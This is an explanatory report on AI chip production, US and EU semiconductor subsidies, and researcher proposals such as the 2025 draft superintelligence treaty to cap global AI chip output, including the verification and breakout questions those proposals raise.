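# Semiconductor subsidies and proposals to cap AI chip output

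## How are AI chips made, and who makes them?

Governments in the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and China pay chipmakers to build more advanced factories. Some AI safety researchers propose an international limit on how many AI chips those factories may produce. If both policies went ahead, taxpayers would pay for production lines that a treaty would bar from running at full capacity.

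AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), are processors built mainly to train or run AI models. Each is sold as a package containing one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, beside stacks of fast memory. Different firms make the parts, often in different countries, and at several steps one to three firms supply nearly the whole world. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on that concentration to track newly made chips.

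### From design to server

Most companies that design AI chips do not own a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. The leading designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States and Huawei in China. Because one AI chip may do several times the work of another, analysts compare these firms by the total computing power of their chips rather than the number sold. The usual measure is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. For its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The ratio comes from specification sheets, and Epoch AI warns that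 actual performance can differ.

Nvidia's chips provide about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, puts Nvidia at 67% of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, Google at 18% and Amazon at 11%. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which charts shipments in that quarter, puts Nvidia at 65.5% but Amazon at 221,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 5%. Part of the gap in Amazon's share may arise because the first source measures total capacity and the second measures one quarter's shipments. Epoch AI has the least confidence in its estimates for Amazon.

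Huawei is far behind American chip designers in the amount of AI computing power it produces. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that in 2026 the United States will produce computing power equivalent to about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and Huawei the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000. The American figure must count chips by who designed them, since a Taiwanese company makes most of the dies.

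TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. In its fabs, machines print circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across, and each wafer yields dozens of large dies. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines for it. Chipmaking equipment as a whole comes from a few allied countries. The American Action Forum attributes 41% of the value added in 2024 to the United States and 24% each to Europe and Japan.

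The most advanced chipmaking processes in volume use, known as the leading edge, now range from the "5-nanometre" generation to the "2-nanometre" one. These are trade names and no longer correspond to a dimension on the chip. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, which is the part of the market that matters for AI. Its share of the whole foundry market, including older processes, is lower. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts it at 72.5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Samsung and Intel are trying to win advanced work from TSMC. Both had 2-nanometre products on sale in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but Intel's was a PC processor and Samsung's was a phone processor.

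High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from separate fabs. Memory makers stack dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, so that data can reach the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Counterpoint Research (2026) puts SK hynix at 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and the American firm Micron at 18%, which gives the two South Korean companies more than four-fifths of the market. SK hynix also led a year earlier, with 64% to Samsung's 15%. Memory has also become the most expensive part of an AI chip. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), HBM makes up about two-thirds of what the four large American designers spent on components by the end of 2025. Memory is the tightest limit on production at Huawei, which US export controls cut off from foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing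 power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory.

Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one working chip. TSMC dominates this step too. Its chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) method places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packages cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compiles trade estimates of 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later, and Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, reports a target of 125,000. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, list as alternatives ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, which have taken on CoWoS work, and Intel, which has its own packaging method.

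The last step is assembling the server. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia earns most of its revenue from Blackwell chips by selling them already mounted on boards and trays. Server makers then build these into complete machines. Super Micro, an American company, is one of the larger server makers.

A finished chip needs logic, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits how many chips can be made. The scarcest part has changed about once a year. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers took 98–99% of CoWoS packaging capacity around the turn of 2025. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and memory became the limit. By the last quarter of 2025, the same four firms were taking 97% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues judged that TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers were in shortest supply, followed by memory.

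### Capacity, output and stock

Discussions of a limit on chips can easily confuse capacity, output and stock. Capacity is the most a fab could produce in a given period, usually stated in wafer starts per month. Output is what the fab actually produces. The stock is all the working AI chips that exist at a given time, regardless of when they were made.

Take a fab that can start 15,000 wafers a month, the level that Wccftech, relaying an industry commentator, reports for TSMC's site in Arizona. Suppose it makes nothing but a large AI chip similar to Nvidia's B200, which has two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres each. A wafer has room for roughly 72 dies of 762 square millimetres, by the count in Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs*, so 70 is a fair round number for the slightly larger B200 die. Not every die works. Epoch AI's central estimate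 of the yield, the working share, is 60%. Packaging then spoils some more; let 90% survive. The sum is:

chips per wafer = (70 dies ÷ 2 dies per chip) × 0.60 × 0.90 ≈ 19

At 15,000 wafers a month, the fab would make about 3.4 million chips a year. If each chip is equivalent to 2.3 H100s, as a TPU v7 is, the year's output is 7.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amount to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were already running in data centres. The table starts with a stock of 20 million and excludes output from all other fabs.

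| | Full use | Half use |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, wafer starts a month | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Wafers started a month | 15,000 | 7,500 |
| Output in a year, chips | 3.4 million | 1.7 million |
| Output in a year, H100-equivalents | 7.8 million | 3.9 million |
| Stock after a year, H100-equivalents | 27.8 million | 23.9 million |

Halving a factory's output does not change its capacity. The owner could return to 15,000 wafers without building anything, as long as the machines and staff were still there. The stock of chips also keeps growing at half output, but more slowly. Chips do wear out, but Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its totals, reasoning that recent sales far exceed the number of old chips retired. That simplification works only while sales keep growing. Under a tight limit on output, whether the stock rose or fell would depend on how many chips were retired.

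A fab's capacity is also more certain when measured in wafers than in chips. Epoch AI estimates the B200's die yield at 40% to 70%, so the same fab, starting the same number of wafers, would make between 2.3 and 4 million chips a year depending on the yield.

A country that owned only this fab could make bare dies, but it would need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging to turn them into finished chips. A B200 carries 192 gigabytes of HBM, which costs about $15 per gigabyte. Running the fab at full capacity for a year would take nearly $11 billion of HBM, including memory lost in failed packages. That is close to a third of the $35 billion that buyers worldwide spent on HBM in 2025.

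### The same lines make phone processors

Leading-edge fabs make other chips as well as AI chips. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines make processors for Apple's phones and laptops, Qualcomm's and MediaTek's phone processors, and processors for Intel's PCs. Until 2026, consumer electronics were the main source of demand for these lines. Epoch AI thinks that in 2025 Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four large American designers of AI chips together. Those four used only 10–12% of all 3- and 5-nanometre wafers that year (the figure varies slightly between Epoch AI's pages), but about nine-tenths of both the HBM and the CoWoS packaging.

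The proportion is rising fast. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, because they include the central processors and networking chips in AI servers and cover only the generation to which AI designers are all moving. TSMC (2026) reports a similar shift in its accounts. "High-performance computing", a category that also includes more than AI chips, brought in 66% of revenue in the second quarter, while smartphones brought in 22%.

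TSMC could shift wafers from phones to AI chips mostly by allocating them to different customers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that reallocating a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would yield about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs, or about 1.5 million more TPU v7s, if there were enough memory and packaging capacity. This implies six or seven Rubins per wafer, about a third of the 19 chips per wafer used in the arithmetic for the Arizona-sized fab, which is a reason to treat that arithmetic as an illustration and not as a forecast.

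Shared production lines make it harder to limit AI chips, but perhaps not impossible. According to the notes to a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the same processes make smartphone chips, but inspectors could easily tell the products apart because current AI chips have a large amount of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. That seems right for finished chips today. But inspecting them would reveal little about what a fab could make next month, and counting fabs or wafer starts would not distinguish AI chips from other chips at all.

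### Two senses of overbuild

Critics of chip subsidies often warn of overcapacity, which can mean two things when a cap on output is also being considered. Commercial overbuild is capacity beyond what buyers want at prices that cover cost. Overbuild relative to a cap is capacity beyond what the cap would let fabs use, even if buyers want all of it.

In 2026 there is little sign of commercial overbuilding at the leading edge. TrendForce describes TSMC's 5/4- and 3-nanometre capacity as fully booked, and Chiam and colleagues expect the 3-nanometre lines to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of the year. The evidence on memory is slightly less clear. In February, TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) pointed to rising inventory and a narrowing gap between supply and demand, which might be the start of a glut. But by May, Epoch AI described all three HBM makers as effectively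 sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some packaging capacity probably stood idle in 2025 while TSMC was adding more. This is weak evidence of overbuilding, because demand for AI chips exceeded supply at the time and the shortage was in memory.

A cap can create the second kind of overbuild in the middle of such a shortage. Suppose buyers would pay for all 3.4 million chips that the Arizona-sized fab could make in a year, but an agreement limits it to 1.7 million. Half of its capacity for AI chips is now surplus, although the fab was a sound investment before the agreement. In an ordinary glut, prices fall and owners stop building. But a cap doesn't remove the buyers, so the price of the permitted chips would probably rise, and the owner could sell what the idle lines would make if the cap were lifted.

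How much equipment a cap would idle depends on the production step. A logic fab could offer its spare wafers to makers of phones and PCs, which the AI boom has been crowding out of the 3-nanometre lines. Memory makers could switch wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, which by March 2026 was earning them margins close to or above those on HBM. CoWoS packaging lines serve AI almost exclusively and have no other market of that size, so a cap would probably idle a larger share of equipment in packaging than at any other step.

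## Who has proposed a cap on AI chip output, and what would it limit?

So far, a cap on AI chip output exists only in researchers' proposals, and few of those include one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Six would track newly made chips, but only two would limit how many chips fabs may make. One is the "Global Compute Pause Button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025). Its main tools, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), are caps on computation, offline licensing and registries of chips. The other is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. It has full treaty wording and a commentary, so it is the best guide to what a cap would involve and what its authors have yet to decide.

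### The production clauses of the 2025 draft

The draft aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict some research. Most of the clauses on chip production support this monitoring. Under Article VI, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the fab to a declared data centre. They would monitor the production of HBM and logic dies, then testing, packaging and assembly. A plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until the coalition's technical body approved the monitoring arrangements.

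Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. For thirteen years, it let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories, weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them. Scher and colleagues concede that chips are harder to monitor, because a chip's appearance reveals little about what it can do.

Article VI is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. Member states could normally sell AI chips to one another. But every sale of equipment for making AI chips, even inside one member state, would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first two members would be the United States and China. The council would consider the risk that the buyer's country would divert the machines or leave the agreement. Read literally, the clause would stop an American toolmaker from supplying a chip factory in Arizona without China's consent.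 Article VI exempts equipment for other advanced chips, but the same leading-edge production lines make both, so the exemption could be hard to apply.

The notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explain the difference. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can produce chips for many years. A country might join the agreement, build up its chip industry under the agreement's protection and then withdraw.

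To guard against that, Article XV of the draft requires a state that leaves to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. But a government determined to build superintelligence might refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

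The other safeguard is the cap itself. Under paragraph 7 of Article VI, the Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The stated purpose is to prevent a build-up of excess capacity that would allow a rapid breakout, meaning an open attempt to build forbidden AI after leaving the agreement. The limits should leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses.

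Article VIII restricts research that would improve AI chips or the methods for making them. The technical body would class each line of research as either controlled or prohibited. Member states could not fund, host or teach prohibited research, which might rule out public money for developing new chipmaking processes. One reason given for the restriction is that new manufacturing methods could let someone make chips that inspectors never see. Another is that more efficient chips need less electricity, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide.

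A cap on AI chip output would not work without Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the dies. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

### What paragraph 7 leaves open

Paragraph 7 contains no number or formula, and the word "may" means the council need never set a limit. The commentary on Article VI explains the tracking and trade rules but does not discuss the cap.

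The council can take new measures only by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could block a cap. Either could also block a sale of equipment. A deadlock would therefore leave output unlimited while stopping new machines from reaching fabs. Once the council had set a cap, one member could presumably also block any increase. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change some rules alone for thirty days, including the training thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research, but not production limits.

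A simple formula would set the cap at the number of chips retired each year plus an allowance for growth. The council would know how many chips are retired, because under Article V a broken or surplus chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If chips lasted five years and their ages were evenly spread, replacing them would take 4 million H100-equivalents a year. If they lasted three years, it would take 6.7 million. In practice most of the chips are recent, so retirements would be few at first and then rise quickly.

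The council would also have to choose a unit for the cap. If it counted chips, owners could replace each old H100 with one Google TPU v7 and more than double their computing power without exceeding the cap. Article VIII would slow the arrival of still faster designs, but the TPU v7 already exists. Counting in H100-equivalents would close this loophole, and the draft already defines that unit for its limit on clusters.

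AI chips are hard to define. The draft's definition covers chips designed primarily for AI and may extend to other hardware that people can repurpose. Scher and colleagues accept that no clear line separates AI chips from the rest, so they propose monitoring any cluster whose total computing power exceeds a threshold, however its chips are classified. That works for a data centre, but a production limit requires classifying each chip before it is installed, and a gaming graphics card could fall on either side. AI chips may be easiest to count at the packaging stage, since TSMC's CoWoS lines serve AI almost exclusively, though a cap applied only there would give makers a reason to develop other packaging methods.

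Another problem is that paragraph 7 is meant to limit capacity but limits output instead, which would leave existing machines in place. A cap might still discourage companies from building new fabs, because they could not sell everything the fabs would make. That effect would be weaker if governments paid for the fabs.

### A full stop would be easier to check

Scher and colleagues considered banning the production of all new AI chips, and they keep the idea as a fallback in case inspectors cannot monitor production and prevent smuggling. A ban would leave fewer chips for anyone to divert, and it would lengthen breakout time if governments also destroyed existing chips. But there would be no new chips for permitted uses, such as running today's AI models for customers, and inspectors would still have to confirm that fabs were not making AI chips. Because they think inspectors can track chips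 and verify how owners use them, they do not think the longer breakout time clearly justifies these drawbacks.

Three of the four authors had described a production ban in more detail a few months earlier. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list tools that governments could use to halt AI development and grade how ready each one is. Two of the tools bear directly on output:

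- Inspectors could visit fabs to enforce a maximum number of chips, or to make sure that a fab produces only approved designs. The authors grade fab inspections "medium", meaning that they need significant work before real use.
- Governments could shut fabs down and confirm it from satellite images and electricity use. The authors grade this "high", meaning that no technical hurdle remains.

The gap between the grades makes sense because outsiders can see that a fab has shut down, but counting a working fab's output requires someone inside. Rival governments would therefore find a partial cap harder to trust than a complete stop, though it would do less harm to the industry.

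Barnett and colleagues also outline a "Chip Production Moratorium", one of five plans they compare. It would pause worldwide production of new AI computing power. Rival states could check one another independently, without finding out what existing chips were computing. Its success would depend on how early it began, because chips already sold would stay in use. Barnett and colleagues think the pause might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without rules on existing chips or research.

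They place the relevant production in "dozens" of advanced fabs. A month later, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make logic dies for AI chips, but called the figure speculative. The first count may include more kinds of fabs. Under either count, inspectors enforcing a numerical cap would have far fewer sites to visit than inspectors looking for chips already in use.

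### Earlier and later proposals

An early treaty draft proposed a "global compute cap" that would have banned AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft would also have had governments report where large concentrations of advanced hardware were, but it would not have limited how much of that hardware companies could make.

A forum post that appears to date from about 2023, *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window*, came closer to regulating chip manufacturing. SIMD processors, such as GPUs, apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once. The author compares them to enriched uranium. The physics of a simple nuclear bomb is not especially secret, but producing the material takes a huge industry that governments can obstruct. Similarly, a ban on AI research could fail if 1% of researchers ignored it, while making advanced chips requires the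 cooperation of many companies in several countries. The post proposes banning or severely regulating faster chips, which would limit the speed of each chip but let companies make as many of the permitted kind as they liked. Article VIII of the 2025 draft, which would restrict the design of better AI chips, has a similar aim.

No proposal published in 2026 appears to set a numerical limit on annual chip output. Some papers that build on the 2025 draft focus on other parts of it. *The Closing Window* (2026) starts from the draft and asks how governments can preserve the option of restraining AI. In its version, officials track new chips so that only monitored data centres receive them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines how an agreement might end, and assumes a ceiling on the computation used for training. Governments would raise the ceiling when an agreed condition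 was met, and a high enough ceiling would effectively end the agreement.

Relaxing an output cap would be harder to reverse than relaxing a training ceiling. Governments could lower a training ceiling again for the next training run, but if they raised an output cap for one year, the extra chips would stay in use after they lowered it.

### Limits that resemble an output cap

News reports use "cap" and "limit" for several kinds of rule on AI chips. Export rules are the only kind in the table below that governments have used. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, relaying Reuters, describes draft American rules that become stricter as the number of chips rises. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. A foreign firm wanting up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from its government. For 200,000 or more, the buyer's country might have to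 invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

| Kind of rule | What it limits | Figure in a published text |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Computation used to train one AI system | 10²⁴ operations (Scher and colleagues) |
| Cluster limit | AI chips held together outside monitored data centres | 16 H100-equivalents (Scher and colleagues) |
| Export rule | Chips that companies may ship to foreign buyers | Steps at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips (The Indian Express) |
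| Output cap | AI chips made in a year | None |

An export rule changes who receives chips but does not necessarily reduce how many fabs make. While demand exceeds supply, a designer that cannot sell to one country can sell the same chips to another buyer.

Together, the cluster limit and the training threshold would make large-scale secret training too slow to be practical. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But the draft sets no limit on the number of chips inside monitored data centres. A company could install a million of them without breaking either rule, as long as it used them only for permitted work.

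If a country left the agreement, the training threshold and the cluster limit would stop restraining it immediately. An output cap would continue to limit it for a time, because the country could not use chips that had never been made. How long this lasted would depend on how many chips the country already had and how fast its fabs could restart.

### Is a cap worth having?

One objection is that better algorithms weaken any limit on hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, the same chips could do work that would have needed 243 times as many at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

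The draft also restricts research on algorithms. In his talk, Scher argued that limiting only hardware or only research would let AI advance through the other. He also called the research ban one of the plan's weak points because it is hard to verify. A few people working on ordinary computers leave much less evidence than a fab does.

The objection is a good reason not to rely on a cap alone, but a cap could still be useful. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this would increase what the world's AI chips can achieve roughly 9.5-fold a year. A cap that kept the stock of chips constant would reduce that growth to threefold. This estimate is rough because both trends could change, and the world's total stock is not the same as the computing power available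 to one developer. Still, it casts doubt on the claim that a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades without restricting research. At threefold a year, ten years of algorithmic progress would be equivalent to having nearly 60,000 times as many chips. The claim could still hold if algorithmic progress slowed sharply, perhaps because researchers lacked chips for their experiments.

Another objection is that monitoring could make a production limit unnecessary. If inspectors can verify that nobody is using chips for forbidden training, another million monitored chips should do little harm. Scher and colleagues give much the same reason for allowing production to continue.

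At present that kind of monitoring depends heavily on people in data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that international proposals rely on tools that are not yet good enough, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how an AI system was trained. Scher said in 2025 that the research was at an early stage and that chips would have to resist tampering by the states that owned them. According to an estimate in the 2025 draft, secure monitoring on the chip would take another two to five years to develop. Until then the draft relies on inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use, and it requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

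If many chips had to stay off, a cap would sacrifice little, because making more chips would bring little benefit and would add to the number a country could switch on after leaving the agreement. If monitoring worked well, a cap would have a greater drawback, because it would prevent useful, permitted work, but it would still offer some protection against a country that expelled the inspectors. The value of a cap therefore depends mainly on how likely a country with many chips is to leave, and neither the draft nor its commentary includes an estimate of that likelihood.

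Cost is also a political obstacle. Scher compared AI with CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol. He put the CFC market at about $10 billion at the time, and Nvidia's market value in 2025 at $4 trillion. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that far more money now depends on continued growth.

### No government appears to have endorsed a cap

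As of December 2026, no government appears to have endorsed a cap on global AI chip output. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They proposed starting with information-sharing and tracking, and leaving binding limits for later.

American policy in 2026 focused on where chips go. In March, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that officials had drafted rules requiring permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, though the administration could still change or drop the draft. In November, Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported a new rule giving the Commerce Secretary wide discretion to decide which buyers need more safeguards. Neither measure would limit total production.

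The United States and China, which would have to agree on a cap under the 2025 draft, have shown little interest in slowing AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace the development of its most advanced models. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that America must stay ahead of China, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). That same weekend President Xi used a summit in New Delhi to promote a China-led network for open-source AI in developing economies. Amodei conceded that a limit the United States and China could verify might not be achievable.

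Later that month the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments could use the talks to discuss chip production, but the announcement did not commit either to limiting it.

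## What do the United States and the European Union pay chipmakers to build?

The United States and the European Union both have laws that support new chip factories, while no government has backed a cap on AI chip output. Most of the American grants go to factories for leading-edge chips, a few of which are already running. The EU's 2023 law has mainly helped factories for older chips, and in June 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement that would also support a leading-edge factory. Both programmes help pay for buildings and machines rather than for AI chips by the unit, and the owners decide later whose chips to make.

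### Grants, loans and a tax credit

Congress passed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, during a worldwide chip shortage and almost four months before ChatGPT appeared. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), a briefing for legislators, lists the act's aims as more domestic capacity, less vulnerable supply chains and a more competitive industry. Some members of Congress also wanted a domestic source of chips for weapons. The American share of world fabrication capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022.

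The Act set aside $39 billion for factories, to be committed by the end of the 2026 fiscal year. The Commerce Department chooses the projects and can offer grants, loans or loan guarantees. Foreign companies may apply, but they must build in the United States. By January 2025 the department had awarded $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans. About $5 billion of the loans went to TSMC, and the rest to SK hynix.

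The third instrument is a tax credit for the cost of building and equipping a chip factory. It began at 25%, and Congress raised it to 35% in 2025. Officials do not select projects for the credit, and it grows with the company's spending, so for a large factory it can be worth much more than the grant. When TSMC won its award, it planned to invest more than $65 billion in Arizona. If all of that qualified at 35%, the credit would be worth nearly $23 billion, compared with a grant of $6.6 billion. The true figure will be lower, because some spending does not qualify and equipment that entered service before 2026 earned the old rate. The Commerce Department took each company's expected credit into account when it set the size of the grant.

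The credit covers only projects that begin construction before the end of 2026. Congress had not extended that deadline by mid-July 2026, when the Congressional Research Service listed an extension as one option for legislators. The deadline gives companies a reason to break ground early, even on fabs that will take years to finish.

### What the grants are for

About $18 billion of the $30.7 billion (59%) was for projects that will make leading-edge logic chips. Leading-edge memory received about $6 billion (20%), and older chips about $3 billion (10%). The rest went to other parts of the supply chain, such as packaging and materials. The Commerce Department defines leading-edge logic broadly, to cover any fab that uses EUV lithography in high volume.

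Five companies received most of the money. The table combines award totals from the Congressional Research Service with project descriptions from *CHIPS Program Office Awards*, a list kept by NIST, the agency that runs the programme. The production dates are the companies' own plans, and several are later than first announced.

| Company | Award | What it supports | Production starts |
|---|---|---|---|
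| TSMC | $6.6 billion grant, about $5 billion in loans | Three logic fabs in Phoenix, Arizona: 4 nm, 3 nm, then 2 nm or better | First fab around the start of 2025, second in 2027, third by about 2030 |
| Intel | $7.9 billion grant, since exchanged for shares | Logic fabs in Arizona (Intel's 18A process) and Ohio (14A), research in Oregon, packaging in New Mexico | Arizona in 2025, Ohio in 2030 |
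| Samsung | $4.7 billion grant | Two 2 nm logic fabs and a research lab in Taylor, Texas; an older process in Austin | Taylor in 2026 |
| Micron | $6.4 billion grant | Two fabs each in New York and Idaho for leading-edge DRAM | Idaho in 2027, New York in late 2030 |
| SK hynix | $458 million grant, $500 million loan | A packaging plant for HBM in West Lafayette, Indiana | 2028 |

Samsung's $4.745 billion award covers both of its Texas sites, Taylor and Austin. NIST lists the full amount under each site, so anyone adding up the list would count it twice. The list also does not show how the award is divided between Taylor's 2-nanometre fabs and the older process in Austin, which serves the defence, aerospace and car industries.

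The award descriptions do not include wafer capacity for the leading-edge fabs. The closest measure is Micron's cleanroom space, 600,000 square feet per fab. The only output figure in the descriptions is for Texas Instruments, whose new fabs in Texas and Utah should make tens of millions of simple chips a day on processes of 28 to 130 nanometres. TSMC itself said in December 2022 that its first two Arizona fabs would together make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month. That is more than three times the 15,000 a month that an industry commentator has reported for the site.

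Packaging received little of the grant money, although it is one of the steps that have limited the supply of AI chips. The four main packaging awards total $1.44 billion, less than 5% of the grants: $500 million to Intel for New Mexico, $458 million to SK hynix, $407 million to Amkor for Arizona and $75 million to Absolics, which is developing a new base material for packages. Amkor's plant is meant to help meet demand for AI chips, but the company has moved the start of production from 2027 to 2028. Until packaging plants like it open, much of the new logic fabs' AI output will have to go abroad for packaging.

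### How the milestone payments work

The Commerce Department agrees on a series of milestones with the company for each project, and pays part of the grant after the company proves that it has reached one. The company therefore has to spend its own money first. *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, describes milestones for putting up buildings, installing equipment and reaching minimum levels of production.

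Each milestone has an anticipated completion date, which a company can miss without penalty, and a later due date, after which it loses the payment. If the company has not finished the whole project by a separate clawback date, the department may demand back what it has already paid.

By April 2026 the department had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42% of the $31.2 billion it had awarded. Eleven companies had reached 24 milestones, about half of them by the anticipated date and all by the due date. Of the 125 milestones that remained, nine were past their anticipated dates. These counts leave out Intel, which no longer has milestones, and seven projects too recent to include. The last project is due to finish in 2033.

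Most of the money paid so far did not depend on those 24 milestones. Intel received $7.865 billion, or 60% of the total, largely under a special agreement. The other companies together received about $5.2 billion. GAO does not break that sum down by company, so it is unclear how much TSMC, Samsung, Micron and SK hynix have each received.

Labour shortages, slow decisions on funding and a lack of customers have all delayed fabs. TSMC put off its first Arizona fab because it could not find enough workers who knew how to install the equipment. Samsung delayed production at Taylor, which it had originally planned to start in 2024. Intel moved the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, and said in 2025 that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. TSMC brought the start of its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to 2027, which an executive attributed to orders related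 to AI.

### The awards since 2025

In March 2025 President Trump called on Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act, arguing that tariffs would do more to bring factories to the United States. Congress kept the Act, and the administration set out to renegotiate the awards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that June that a grant of 4% or less of a project's cost seemed more appropriate than the larger shares his predecessors had agreed. At the time, only two of the 40 projects had grants of 5% or less.

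TSMC's and Micron's grants fell below 4% of their planned investment because the companies promised to invest more. TSMC had already raised its plans for Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025. Its grant stayed the same, while Micron's grew by $275 million. Samsung's grant was still 12.8% of its planned investment. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly cancelled or reduced.

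Many of the other changes were smaller. Between January 2025 and April 2026 the department amended its agreements with 14 companies. Some amendments dropped a requirement to provide childcare for employees, and others removed or revised a requirement to share unusually high profits with the government. One company delayed two projects by two years so that it could add a third elsewhere and open it sooner. GAO does not name the company, but the description fits Micron, which delayed its New York fabs and now plans two in Idaho.

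The US government went much further with Intel, taking 9.9% of the company's shares, worth $8.9 billion at the time, in August 2025. In return it agreed to release the $5.7 billion still unpaid from Intel's factory grant and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a separate programme for making chips for the military. The deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder. It also gave the government the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51%. Intel's finance chief said the arrangement was meant to deter the company from selling that business. Intel has warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could void the deal.

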